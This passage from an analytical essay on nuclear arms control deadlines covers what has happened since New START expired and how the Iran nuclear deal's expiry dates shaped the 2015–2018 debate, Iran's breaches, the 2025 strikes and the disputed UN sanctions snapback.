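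### What has happened since expiry

Two days after the treaty lapsed, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked about a replacement. When the six months ended, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no limits.

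Outsiders cannot easily tell what either country has done with its deployed warheads in these months. Russia says it will stay within the old limits as long as the United States does, but it no longer provides counts that could confirm this. Analysts can count silos, submarines and bombers in satellite images, but not the warheads inside a missile. Both countries could load stored warheads onto existing missiles, so the number deployed could rise without any new construction.

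There is better evidence of preparation. To comply with New START, the US Navy had closed four missile tubes on each of its Ohio-class submarines. A budget law that Trump signed in July 2025 provided $62 million to convert tubes on these submarines to hold additional missiles, but barred the Pentagon from committing the money before 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty expired. The government was clearly planning around the expiry date, if on a small scale, although concern about China probably motivated the plan more than the date did.

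In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on Washington's declared readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", presumably the stored warheads. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and Gatilov was describing American intentions, so his remark is not evidence that the United States has loaded more warheads.

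In 2025 Russia offered the kind of informal pledge that both sides had accepted in 1977, so the lack of another legal extension does not explain why the United States stopped supporting the limits. Carter and Gromyko were negotiating the last details of a successor agreement in 1977, whereas in 2026 the two countries had not agreed on which states a successor should include. An informal pledge would also have been harder to trust than in 1977, because New START limited warheads as well as launchers and the inspections that had checked them had ended.

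Lewis has proposed a pledge that would not need inspectors. The United States, Russia and China would each promise to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers as long as the other two did. By his estimate China has about 492, or 642 if it fills every silo, so all three could agree without dismantling anything. He acknowledges that the pledge would not stop China from moving towards parity in warheads. Like the 1972 freeze, it would still allow each country to put more warheads on the missiles it already has.

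## The Iran deal's schedule of end dates and the argument over it, 2015 to 2018

The limits in the Iran nuclear deal were to lapse in stages between 2020 and 2041, and a few commitments had no end date. Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) concluded the deal in Vienna on 14 July 2015 and called it the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or JCPOA. Iran accepted limits that the NPT does not impose, in exchange for relief from most of the sanctions on its economy.

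The dispute began in 2003, when the IAEA reported that Iran had secret nuclear facilities at Natanz. Iran suspended enrichment under an agreement with France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3), but resumed work on its centrifuges in 2006. The UN Security Council then demanded that it stop, and imposed sanctions. An interim deal in November 2013 froze most of the programme while the two sides negotiated.

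### What ended when

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), agreed between Iran and the E3/EU+3 (the six powers and the European Union), sets the nuclear limits. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, contains the arms and missile restrictions.

| Length | Restriction or commitment | Lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | UN restrictions on arms transfers to and from Iran | October 2020 |
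| 8 years | UN missile restrictions, including a non-binding call on Iran not to develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles | October 2023 |
| 10 years | No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching at Natanz, all of the first-generation IR-1 type | January 2026 |
| 15 years | Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent; a stockpile of no more than 300 kg; no enrichment at the Fordow site; no uranium metal | January 2031 |
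| 20 years | IAEA surveillance of the production of key centrifuge parts | January 2036 |
| 25 years | IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | January 2041 |
| No end | A promise never to seek nuclear weapons; a ban on listed weapons-design work; early notice to the IAEA of new nuclear facilities; export of the Arak reactor's spent fuel for as long as it runs | None |

The deal's end dates were counted from two different days. For the UN restrictions, the count began on Adoption Day, 18 October 2015, when the deal took effect. For most nuclear limits, it began on Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the required cuts and most sanctions ended.

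Transition Day was due eight years after Adoption Day. The European Union would then end its remaining nuclear sanctions, the US administration would ask Congress to repeal sanctions that the administration had only suspended, and Iran would seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Transition Day could come sooner if the IAEA reached its "Broader Conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. The same finding could end the arms restrictions early, according to the resolution's text as quoted by the Washington Institute, an American think tank.

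The Broader Conclusion could bring the end dates forward, but the restrictions would lapse on schedule even if inspectors never reached it. Kerr and Katzman (2018) reported for the US Congress, in *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*, that the IAEA has taken five to seven years on average to reach this conclusion for countries with complex nuclear programmes.

Resolution 2231 was due to end on Termination Day, 18 October 2025, and the snapback procedure would end with it. Under snapback, any participating state could report a serious breach to the Security Council, which then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it failed to, the old sanctions returned. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back but not to stop them. Snapback was the easiest way to punish a breach, but it would expire before the main nuclear limits, three months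 before the one on centrifuges and more than five years before the one on the stockpile.

The deal also set a timetable for Iran's preparations. From the end of year eight, Iran could build up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced models, the IR-6 and IR-8, but without the rotors they need to work. Six months later it could start testing up to 30 of each model. After year ten it could build complete machines at the same rate, but had to store them under IAEA monitoring until it needed them under its long-term enrichment plan. Unlike the Washington treaty, the JCPOA limited how fast a party could build up before the restrictions expired and put that build-up under inspection.

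### The breakout arithmetic

Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. It does not include building the bomb. American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it.

The calculation uses the separative work unit, a measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.71 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent. Centrifuges divide a quantity of feed *F* into a richer product *P* and a poorer waste *W*. If the shares of uranium-235 in them are *f*, *p* and *w*, the work required is

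*P* × V(*p*) + *W* × V(*w*) − *F* × V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)].

The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing this takes about 6,060 kg of natural uranium and 5,360 separative work units if the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. An IR-1 centrifuge performs roughly one unit a year, so 5,060 of them would need about 55 weeks.

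Iran could instead start with its permitted stockpile, which was limited to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. That amount contains about 203 kg of uranium. Using it would reduce the remaining work to about 4,420 units and the time to 46 weeks, close to the one year that officials promised.

A larger stockpile makes much more difference, because most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning. Enriching natural uranium to 3.67 percent discards almost nine-tenths of the material and takes 64 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent enrichment. By 20 percent enrichment, about 90 percent of the work is done, a figure Kerr and Katzman also give. With about 1,100 kg of hexafluoride at 3.67 percent, Iran would need no natural uranium for a first bomb and have only 1,920 units of work left.

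| Situation | Units of work a year | Stock of gas at 3.67 percent | Time for one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2013, 8,800 IR-1s running at Natanz | 8,800 | Over 1,100 kg | 11 weeks |
| Years 1 to 10, 5,060 IR-1s | 5,060 | 300 kg | 46 weeks |
| End of year 13, 2,000 advanced machines | 10,000 | 300 kg | 23 weeks |
| After year 15, 2,800 advanced machines | 14,000 | Over 1,100 kg | 7 weeks |
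| Later, a plant that could fuel one large power reactor | 100,000 | Over 1,100 kg | 1 week |

The table assumes that each advanced machine does five units a year, that Iran builds them as fast as the deal allows, and that it installs them all and retires the IR-1s. It leaves out the time to rearrange the machines and any losses, so the real times would be longer. It also leaves out secret plants and the thousands of IR-1s in storage, which could shorten the times. The first row fits the official estimate of two to three months, which suggests the method is about right.

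After year ten, the limit on the stockpile would matter most. With 2,800 advanced centrifuges and only 300 kg of uranium gas, breakout would take about 16 weeks, but lifting the stockpile limit would cut that to seven. Iran could also enrich further once the 3.67 percent limit lapsed. If it held about 126 kg of uranium at 20 percent, which the NPT allows, breakout with the same centrifuges could take about two weeks.

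### Why Iran wanted dates

Iran has long argued that Article IV of the NPT, which protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy, gives it a right to enrich uranium. In 2012 it asked the six powers to recognise this right publicly. The Obama administration refused because it did not think the treaty contained such a right. End dates let Iran accept limits without conceding that they were permanent obligations, and let the United States accept an Iranian enrichment programme without recognising a right to it.

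The JCPOA's wording reflects Iran's concern about its status. It calls the limits "voluntary measures" and says they set no precedent for other states. Its preface says Iran's enrichment would gradually grow into a commercial programme. If Iran carried out the deal, the powers would treat its nuclear programme "in the same manner" as that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT. The treaty already divides its members into nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states, and permanent limits would have put Iran in a third class by itself.

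Iran also had a fair legal argument against permanent limits. A speaker at a Carnegie Endowment (2015) discussion pointed out that the NPT offers no basis for them beyond the ban on making a weapon. The earlier Security Council resolutions had not demanded permanent restrictions either. Iran's critics could reply that it had broken its inspection agreement and that other states had no reason to trust it with a large enrichment plant. But this supports limits only until Iran has restored confidence, and the two sides would never have agreed on when it had done so.

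By 2013 the powers had accepted that a final deal would have an end date. The interim deal, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, described a final agreement that would last "for a period to be agreed upon". By March 2015 President Barack Obama was insisting on at least ten years, according to the Belfer Center's *Belfer Iran Brief*. The final deal kept the centrifuge limit for ten years and the stockpile limit for 15. Separate end dates gave the negotiators more to trade than a single date would have, since each side could emphasize the dates it liked best.

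The arms and missile dates were a more obvious compromise. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What the Iran Deal Says (and Doesn’t Say) about Iran’s Ballistic Missiles*, cited testimony by John Kerry, the US secretary of state, that Russia, China and Iran had wanted these restrictions lifted at once and the four Western powers had not. In the last days of the talks, the two sides settled on five years for arms and eight for missiles.

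Arms Control Wonk's *The Iran Deal* (2015) compared the April 2015 framework for the JCPOA to the SALT I freeze of 1972, another executive agreement of limited duration. Unlike the freeze, the JCPOA had no planned successor. It also had no procedure for deciding whether to extend it. Ministers would meet every two years but could act only by consensus, so Iran could block any extension.

### The case against the dates

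Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, attacked the emerging deal in a speech to the US Congress on 3 March 2015. "We're better off without it," he said (excerpts in The Iran Primer, *Netanyahu Speech*, 2015). He objected that the deal would leave Iran with a large nuclear infrastructure and lift the restrictions after about a decade, so Iran could get the bomb by complying and waiting. He also expected Iran's neighbours to start their own nuclear programmes.

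Netanyahu wanted the restrictions to end when Iran met certain conditions, not on a set date. According to MPR News' *Netanyahu blasts 'a very bad deal' with Iran in speech to Congress* (2015), he wanted them to stay until Iran stopped attacking its neighbours, supporting terrorism and threatening to destroy Israel. This would have tied the limits to the behaviour that made Israel fear an Iranian bomb. But Iran would have had to change its foreign policy to get the limits on its centrifuges lifted, and its adversaries would have judged whether the change was real.

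In April two former US secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, made a similar argument about technology. In a passage quoted in the Independent Women's Forum's *Marie Harf on Henry Kissinger* (2015), they warned that Iran could improve its nuclear technology during the agreement and then quickly install centrifuges with at least five times the capacity of its current ones. They thought the "gradual expiration" of the limits would let Iran become a major nuclear, industrial and military power, able to build a weapon when it chose.

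Some American senators feared that the deal would give up the pressure that had led Iran to negotiate. At a U.S. Senate hearing during the talks, one senator said it was a "false narrative" that the United States could quickly or easily rebuild the sanctions. He warned of leaving Iran a threshold state, one with no bomb but able to make one soon. The final terms partly supported this argument. Iran received most of its sanctions relief on Implementation Day, including access to roughly $100 billion in frozen revenue, while the powers received the benefit of Iran's nuclear limits year by year.

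Critics also argued that the deal made a large enrichment programme legitimate. The panel in Iran Watch's *The Iran Deal* called legitimacy Iran's largest and longest-sought gain, and thought the agreement offered Iran the surest route to threshold status. The panel added that Iran would lose a lot by leaving, which makes cheating less likely. A state that expects to get what it wants lawfully in year 15 has good reason not to cheat before then. The end date therefore promised Iran a reward for complying, unlike the last round of the repeated game.

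Obama gave the critics their most quoted line in an April 2015 interview with NPR. He said a more relevant fear was that in "year 13, 14, 15" Iran would have advanced centrifuges and its breakout time "would have shrunk almost down to zero". The State Department's spokeswoman, Marie Harf, said he had been describing what would happen without a deal, according to The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back ‘near-zero’ Iran breakout time comment*. Her account is hard to reconcile with the transcript, in which Obama was explaining what the deal would achieve and went on to acknowledge that breakout times might be much shorter in years 13 and 14.

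In an August interview with NPR, reported in KPBS's *Obama* (2015), he was asked about it again and said that after 15 years the breakout time would return to roughly its current level, "a matter of months". The arithmetic supports this estimate better for the first few years. At the permitted rate of production, Iran's breakout time would have been about five months at the end of year 13 and several weeks soon after year 15. Near-zero breakout would have required much better machines, a stock of more highly enriched uranium or a commercial-sized plant. But the JCPOA explicitly referred to a future commercial programme, so the April remark was wrong mainly about the timing.

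### What the dates bought

Obama mainly argued that a temporary limit was better than none. The deal would lengthen Iran's breakout time from a few months to a year, so for at least a decade the world could respond if Iran rushed to build a bomb. He asked why the deal was bad if breakout time would only return to its earlier length afterwards. After Netanyahu's speech, Obama complained that the prime minister had offered no workable alternative, and said that without a deal Iran would immediately speed up its programme, with no constraints and no outside insight into it (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Netanyahu knocks U.S. tack*, 2015).

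Defenders also pointed to inspections that had no end date. Iran would remain under its basic IAEA inspection agreement and apply the Additional Protocol, which would help inspectors look for secret sites. American intelligence considered such sites Iran's more likely route to weapons-grade uranium. But these inspections were not guaranteed to last. Iran had signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 and stopped observing it in 2006, and under the JCPOA it would apply the protocol only provisionally until its parliament ratified it. Daily access to Natanz and the fast procedure for settling disputes over suspicious sites would both end after 15 years, when Iran would also become free to expand its program.

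Another argument was that Iran's politics might change. Obama thought sanctions relief could strengthen Iranian moderates, but he argued that the deal was good even if Iran remained implacably hostile. In *Weighing Concerns and Assurances About a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015), a briefing book for policymakers, the Iran Project wrote that the mutual distrust was unlikely to pass soon or easily. If it had lasted until 2031, Iran's adversaries would have faced a hostile government with far greater enrichment capacity.

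Obama said that in that case a future president would still have every option he had. This claim was too strong, because Iran would have been richer and had more centrifuges, and foreign companies would have had business there to protect. Iran was also free to improve its defences, and in April 2016 Russia began delivering S-300 air defence missiles, which would make an airstrike harder. But after years of inspections the United States would have known much more about the programme, which would help with either a strike or a negotiation.

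A statement published by the Washington Institute during the talks called for the United States to declare that it would prevent Iran from producing enough material for a bomb, both during the agreement and after it expired. Such a promise might have reassured Israel and discouraged Iran from treating expiry as permission. It would also have undermined what Iran thought it had been offered, since the United States makes no such threat against most members of the NPT.

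The defenders had the better case for signing in 2015. None of the critics identified a permanent agreement that Iran would accept, and refusing the deal would have left Iran's breakout time at two or three months, with no limit on the further growth of its nuclear programme. But the critics were right that the deal postponed the disagreement over Iran's status and would settle it in Iran's favour in 2031 if nothing else happened. The United States and its allies would have to obtain a further agreement before then, with less to offer because they had already lifted most of the sanctions.

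The deal might have been stronger if more of the sanctions relief had depended on later steps, or if snapback had lasted as long as the stockpile limit. Either change would have given the powers more leverage in the final years. Whether Iran would have agreed to either change is unknown, but neither would have required it to accept permanent inferiority.

Congress never approved the deal. The House of Representatives rejected a bill to approve it by 269 votes to 162, while supporters in the Senate blocked a resolution of disapproval. The review period ended on 17 September 2015 without a decision, and the deal went ahead on the president's authority. In April, NPR had asked Obama whether a successor could withdraw on the first day in office, as one possible Republican candidate had promised. He replied that any president who won election would know enough about foreign policy not to call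 such agreements into question.

### The attempt to remove the dates

Donald Trump campaigned against the deal in 2016, promising at various times to renegotiate it, enforce it strictly or abandon it. His first secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, complained in April 2017 that it "only delays" Iran's goal of becoming a nuclear state. On 13 October, Trump declined to give Congress a certification required by American law. The IAEA had not found Iran in breach of its main commitments, but Tillerson said he could not certify that the sanctions relief was proportionate to what Iran had done. Withholding certification gave Congress a fast way to restore sanctions, but Congress did not use it.

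On 12 January 2018 Trump said he would not waive the sanctions again unless European allies agreed to fix the deal's "terrible flaws". His officials wanted a follow-on agreement with the Europeans on missiles, inspections and the limits that had expiry dates. Trump also asked Congress for a law to keep Iran at least a year from producing enough material for a bomb. The law would let the United States restore its nuclear sanctions at any time, with no end date, if Iran failed to meet the law's conditions.

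That one-year test would have turned a temporary limit into a permanent one. A plant big enough to fuel even one large power reactor would have failed it, so Iran could never have had the commercial programme promised in the JCPOA. The United States and the E3 could agree to punish Iran for exceeding such a limit, but they needed Iran's consent to change its commitments, and Iran repeatedly refused to renegotiate.

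American and E3 officials met several times over the following months. The European leaders were willing to consider further restrictions but urged Trump to stay in the deal and build on it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The talks did not produce terms that satisfied Trump. On the morning of 8 May, Ed Royce, the chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, told a House hearing that American negotiators had been right to seek a solution to the deal's "sunset problem".

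Later that day, Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would restore its sanctions. The JCPOA had no withdrawal clause. American officials had long said it was not legally binding, but an EU official argued that Resolution 2231 had made its commitments binding. The other parties opposed the decision and said they would keep implementing the deal.

The American withdrawal fits the prediction that states wanting a limit will try to move its end date or abandon the agreement before that date. But the end dates were only one reason for it. Trump's officials also objected that the deal did not restrict Iran's missiles and that sanctions relief gave Iran more money for armed groups in the region. The timing followed an American election more closely than the deal's schedule, since the centrifuge limit had more than seven years left and the stockpile limit more than twelve.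 The withdrawal also gave Iran grounds to stop observing both limits early.

On 21 May the new secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, set out what the United States wanted from a new agreement. Iran would have to stop enriching uranium altogether, permanently abandon any work on nuclear weapons and give inspectors unrestricted access throughout the country. He also demanded that it end its missile development and its support for armed groups across the Middle East. In return he offered to lift the sanctions and restore full diplomatic relations. Iranian officials had already ruled out negotiating a new agreement.

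## How the Iran deal reached its end date, 2018 to 2025

By 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to end, Iran had been exceeding the JCPOA's nuclear limits for more than six years. Its breaches followed the American withdrawal and later pressure on Iran, and most came about a decade before the limits would have lapsed. The end dates influenced the other parties more than Iran. In 2020 and 2025, an approaching expiry led governments to try to restore all UN sanctions, and in 2023 the E3 kept sanctions that were due to end.

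### Iran passes the limits

Iran broadly kept to the deal for a year after Trump left it. From 8 May 2019, it dropped its nuclear commitments step by step, and by 23 February 2021 it had stopped carrying them out altogether, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The *Timeline* from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) lists the main breaches. The last column below shows when the JCPOA's own schedule would have lifted each limit.

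| Date | Step | Limit due to lapse |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Stockpile passes 300 kg; enrichment rises to 4.5 percent | January 2031 |
| September 2019 | Advanced centrifuges begin enriching uranium | January 2026 |
| November 2019 | Enrichment resumes at Fordow | January 2031 |
| January 2021 | Enrichment to 20 percent | January 2031 |
| February 2021 | First uranium metal, 3.6 grams | January 2031 |
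| April 2021 | Enrichment to 60 percent | January 2031 |

Iran took these steps between six and twelve years early. It breached the deal openly, whereas critics of the end dates had mainly feared that it would prepare lawfully and then expand its programme lawfully. Iran's Foreign Ministry (2025) called the steps "phased, proportionate, and reversible remedial measures" taken in response to the American withdrawal and Europe's failure to deliver the promised trade.

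Iran's larger steps tended to follow particular clashes. Iran returned to 20 percent enrichment weeks after the assassination of its leading nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020. In June 2022 the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticising Iran over unexplained traces of uranium, and Iran removed 27 monitoring cameras. That November, a week after the board passed another resolution criticising it, Iran began enriching to 60 percent at Fordow. None of these steps matched a date in the JCPOA's schedule.

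Talks on restoring the deal failed the same year. According to the E3's foreign ministers, Iran twice rejected proposed texts. Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025) forwarded the ministers' account to the Security Council in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*. The deal may have been less worth saving because its original schedule would have capped Iran's centrifuges for less than four more years. A more visible obstacle was Iran's demand that the IAEA close its investigation of the uranium traces.

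Iran's behaviour in the last year before Termination Day looks more like a race against a deadline. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew from 87.5 kg in February 2023 to 182 kg in late 2024, or four to five kilograms a month. Over the following months it grew by around 35 kg a month. Iran International's *Iran is only non-nuclear armed state enriching uranium to 60%, IAEA says* (2025) reported a total of 275 kg by March 2025, and the IAEA put the stock at 440.9 kg as of 13 June.

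But the October date would not have made any of this uranium lawful under the deal, since the limit on enrichment ran until 2031. A growing stock also strengthened the E3's case for restoring sanctions while they still could. The IAEA's board had passed another resolution criticizing Iran in November 2024, and Trump had returned to office in January and resumed his policy of "maximum pressure". Iran was probably responding to that pressure and building up a stock to bargain with.

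By June 2025 Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, almost 49 times what the JCPOA allowed. Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb would take about 60 units of separative work starting from Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium, compared with 5,360 starting from natural uranium. A single cascade of 174 advanced centrifuges could do those 60 units of work in about four weeks.

### October 2020: the arms embargo

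The UN restrictions on arms transfers were the first to reach their end date. On 14 August 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to keep them in force until it decided otherwise, which would have removed the end date. Only one other member voted for the draft, while two voted against and 11 abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Announces Failure to Adopt Text on Iran Sanctions*.

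Six days later Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, tried to use snapback to restore every UN sanction on Iran. The United States had left the JCPOA two years earlier but argued that it was still a listed participant, and paragraph 10 of the UN Security Council's resolution does list it among the "JCPOA participants". Other members replied that a state could not abandon the deal and keep its privileges. The E3 wrote that the American notification was "incapable of having any legal effect", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Defies United States on Sanctions Snapback*. An Iranian statement carried by the Iranian news agency ISNA (2020) said that 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected the American claim.

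The embargo ended on schedule on 18 October. The approaching date clearly affected when the United States acted, since Pompeo turned to snapback only after failing to extend the embargo. It mattered less as a motive, because the United States was trying to save the embargo by reviving sanctions it had wanted back since 2018.

The embargo's end date may also have held Iran back for a while. The Arms Control Association's *UN Restrictions on Iran's Arms Trade Expire* called the end of the embargo one of the few benefits Iran still got from the deal. If Iran had gone much further in breaching the deal before October, the E3 might have used snapback themselves, and the embargo would have stayed. Iran made its biggest jumps in enrichment, to 20 and then 60 percent, in the six months after the embargo expired. But Fakhrizadeh was assassinated in the same period, so it is hard to know how much difference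 the date made.

### October 2023: Transition Day

The UN's missile restrictions lapsed automatically on 18 October 2023. European governments had to lift their own sanctions due to end that day, but they refused, citing Iran's breaches (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2025). Iran was also supposed to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, which it had stopped applying in February 2021.

The E3 could also have kept the UN's missile restrictions by using snapback before the date, but that would have brought back all the other UN sanctions too. Keeping their own sanctions was a much smaller step, but Iran, Russia and China later cited it as evidence that the E3 had broken the deal and no longer had the legal right to use snapback. The E3 maintained that they had always kept their commitments.

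### The strikes of June 2025

The United States and Iran began new talks in 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement under the NPT. The same day, Iran told the agency that it would open another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and replace older centrifuges at Fordow with advanced ones. Israel attacked the next morning, and the United States later joined in. The attacks, which ended on 24 June, hit seven facilities that held nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, as well as an unfinished reactor.

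Inspectors had planned to visit the new Isfahan site on 13 June. The agency cancelled the visit and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Davenport wrote in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025) that Iran had probably moved its uranium enriched to 60 percent to tunnels at Isfahan too deep for American bombs to destroy.

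The strikes came four months before Termination Day, but there is little sign that the date brought them forward. Snapback's expiry would make it harder to restore UN sanctions, but would not make it harder to bomb Natanz. A government worried mainly about losing snapback could have pressed the E3 to use it. The limit on centrifuges was due to lapse in January 2026, but it no longer restrained Iran, which had installed more than 20,000. Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent and the poor progress of diplomacy better explain the timing.

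The end dates did contribute indirectly. They were one of Trump's reasons for leaving the deal in 2018, and Iran built up the stock after he left. But the number of months left on the schedule in 2025 had little to do with the buildup.

### How snapback worked

Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the JCPOA and paragraphs 11 to 13 of Resolution 2231 set out the snapback procedure in five steps.

1. A participant that thought another was breaking the deal took its complaint to the Joint Commission, on which all the participants sat. This stage could last up to 35 days, or longer if everyone agreed.
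2. If the complaint remained unresolved, the participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". That started a 30-day clock.
3. The Council then had to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
4. The resolution needed nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.
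5. If it failed, the old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The state that had complained could prevent this by reporting that the parties had resolved the problem.

Before 18 October 2025, a deadlock in the UN Security Council would bring back its sanctions on Iran. After that date, restoring them would require a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

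The E3's practical deadline was earlier, because the 30-day period meant they had to notify the Council by about 17 September. They also wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's rotating presidency on 1 October, so they set themselves a deadline of the end of August.

### The offer of a delay

The E3 (2025) warned in a letter of 8 August that they were ready to trigger snapback if Iran neither reached a diplomatic solution by the end of the month nor accepted an extension. They offered to prolong Resolution 2231, and with it their power to restore sanctions, if Iran

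- let inspectors back into its nuclear sites;
- accounted for its highly enriched uranium;
- resumed negotiations with the United States.

The E3 judged that Iran had not taken up the offer, and notified the Council on 28 August. They said they would keep discussing an extension during the 30 days.

Russia and China proposed their own six-month extension, to 18 April 2026. Russia's first draft would also have barred the Council from any substantive discussion of the deal during that time. Western members objected that this would stop the E3 from using snapback. Russia and China removed the clause, but their draft still included no requirements for Iran. Both sides were willing to move the date but disagreed about what Iran should have to do in return.

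On 9 September Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. They kept the text secret and described it differently. It reportedly required Iran to send a report on its highly enriched uranium first and then negotiate how inspectors would work, but it set no deadlines. Security Council Report pointed out that the E3 could not have checked before the 30 days ended whether Iran was carrying it out.

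The *Iran Nuclear Tracker September 2025 Quarterly Update* (2025) from JINSA, an American advocacy think tank, warned that the Cairo agreement let Iran stall until Russia took the Security Council presidency and could try to delay snapback past 18 October. Stalling would work only if the E3 stopped the snapback countdown in return for Iran's promises. Otherwise, the sanctions would return before Russia's presidency began.

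South Korea, which held the presidency in September, put forward the required resolution to continue the relief. It failed on 19 September with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The extension proposed by Russia and China failed by the same margin a week later, according to Security Council Report. Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported both texts. Each fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so no permanent member had to rely on its veto.

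Abbas Araghchi, the Iranian foreign minister, blamed the United States for the failure, saying that Iran and France had made progress on a framework for an extension but France could not get American approval. The E3 replied that Iran had never engaged seriously with their offer. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, the evening of the 27th in New York.

### Use it or lose it

The E3 first took Iran's breaches to the Joint Commission in January 2020 and could have gone to the Security Council much sooner than they did. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent since April 2021, and talks on restoring the deal collapsed in 2022, but the E3 waited until seven weeks before their power expired. In the notification that Beutin and colleagues delivered, the ministers said they had decided to act "before the termination of provisions" of the resolution.

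The deadline probably determined when the E3 acted. The loss of inspections in June gave them another reason to act, but it did not by itself require a decision by the end of August. Their offer of an extension is better evidence of the deadline's effect, because it suggests that they would have preferred to keep snapback in reserve. If snapback had lasted until 2031, like the limit on the stockpile, they could have waited a few months to see what Iran did under the Cairo agreement.

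The E3's use of snapback led Iran to suspend the Cairo agreement, though President Masoud Pezeshkian said the country would stay in the NPT. The E3 may not have lost much, since the IAEA reported in November that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement. The deadline put pressure on Iran, which made proposals in September. It had less reason to do so earlier, when the E3 could still wait.

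Three weeks before Termination Day, snapback restored resolutions that ban Iran from enriching uranium and have no end date. Russia complained that there was also no agreed procedure for lifting them.

### Did Resolution 2231 end?

Iran, Russia and China say the sanctions never returned and that Resolution 2231 ended on 18 October 2025. They rely on paragraph 8 of the resolution, under which all of the resolution's provisions terminate ten years after Adoption Day and the Council stops considering the Iranian nuclear issue. The E3 and the United States say the six earlier resolutions, passed between 2006 and 2010, have been back in force since 28 September.

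Paragraph 9 of the UN Security Council's resolution cancels the termination if snapback has already restored the old resolutions. Whether all the restrictions expired on 18 October or none did therefore depends on whether the E3's notification in August was valid. The two sides can disagree about that and still agree on what the end date meant.

Iran disputes the notification, arguing that the E3 lost the right to use snapback by failing to deliver the deal's economic benefits and by keeping sanctions after Transition Day. Russia's *Foreign Ministry Statement on Expiration of UN Security Council Resolution 2231* (2025) cites the general principle that a state which systematically violates an agreement cannot use its benefits. Iran also compares the E3 with the United States in 2020, when the Council refused to act on the American notification. The comparison is weak, because the United States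 had announced that it was leaving the JCPOA, while the E3 had stayed and continued to meet with Iran in the Joint Commission.

Iran's Foreign Ministry also argued that the two September votes showed there was no consensus behind the notification. But snapback did not need consensus. Continuing the sanctions relief required nine votes, and it got four. The ministry had more political support than these votes suggest. In October, the Non-Aligned Movement's 121 members called for the resolution to end in accordance with paragraph 8, though their statement did not address paragraph 9.

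Iran has a better argument about procedure. The JCPOA required a state to go through the Joint Commission before going to the Council. The E3 began that process in January 2020 and later suspended it, according to Security Council Report. The E3 reply that the participants agreed to extend the talks, that the commission kept reviewing the breaches, and that Iran had more than five years to resolve them. It is debatable whether a complaint from 2020 could still support a notification in 2025, when the breaches were far worse but the E3 had not repeated the formal steps.

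The E3 have the stronger case on the text of the resolution. Paragraph 11 requires only notice from a participant that "believes" another has committed significant non-performance. The Council does not have to approve the notice first, and paragraph 12 restores the sanctions automatically. Russia objects that the UN Secretariat had no authority to announce their return, but if the return was automatic, the Secretariat was only recording it.

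The Council has not resolved the dispute and is unlikely to, because both sides include members with a veto. Each government applies or ignores the sanctions depending on which reading it accepts.

### Reporting after the disputed expiry

In December 2015 the IAEA's board agreed to keep the JCPOA on its agenda until ten years after Adoption Day, unless inspectors reached their Broader Conclusion sooner. In October 2025 China, Iran and Russia told the agency by letter that its mandate to report under Resolution 2231 had lapsed. Fu, Iravani and Nebenzia (2025) forwarded that letter to the Security Council in *Letter dated 30 October 2025*.

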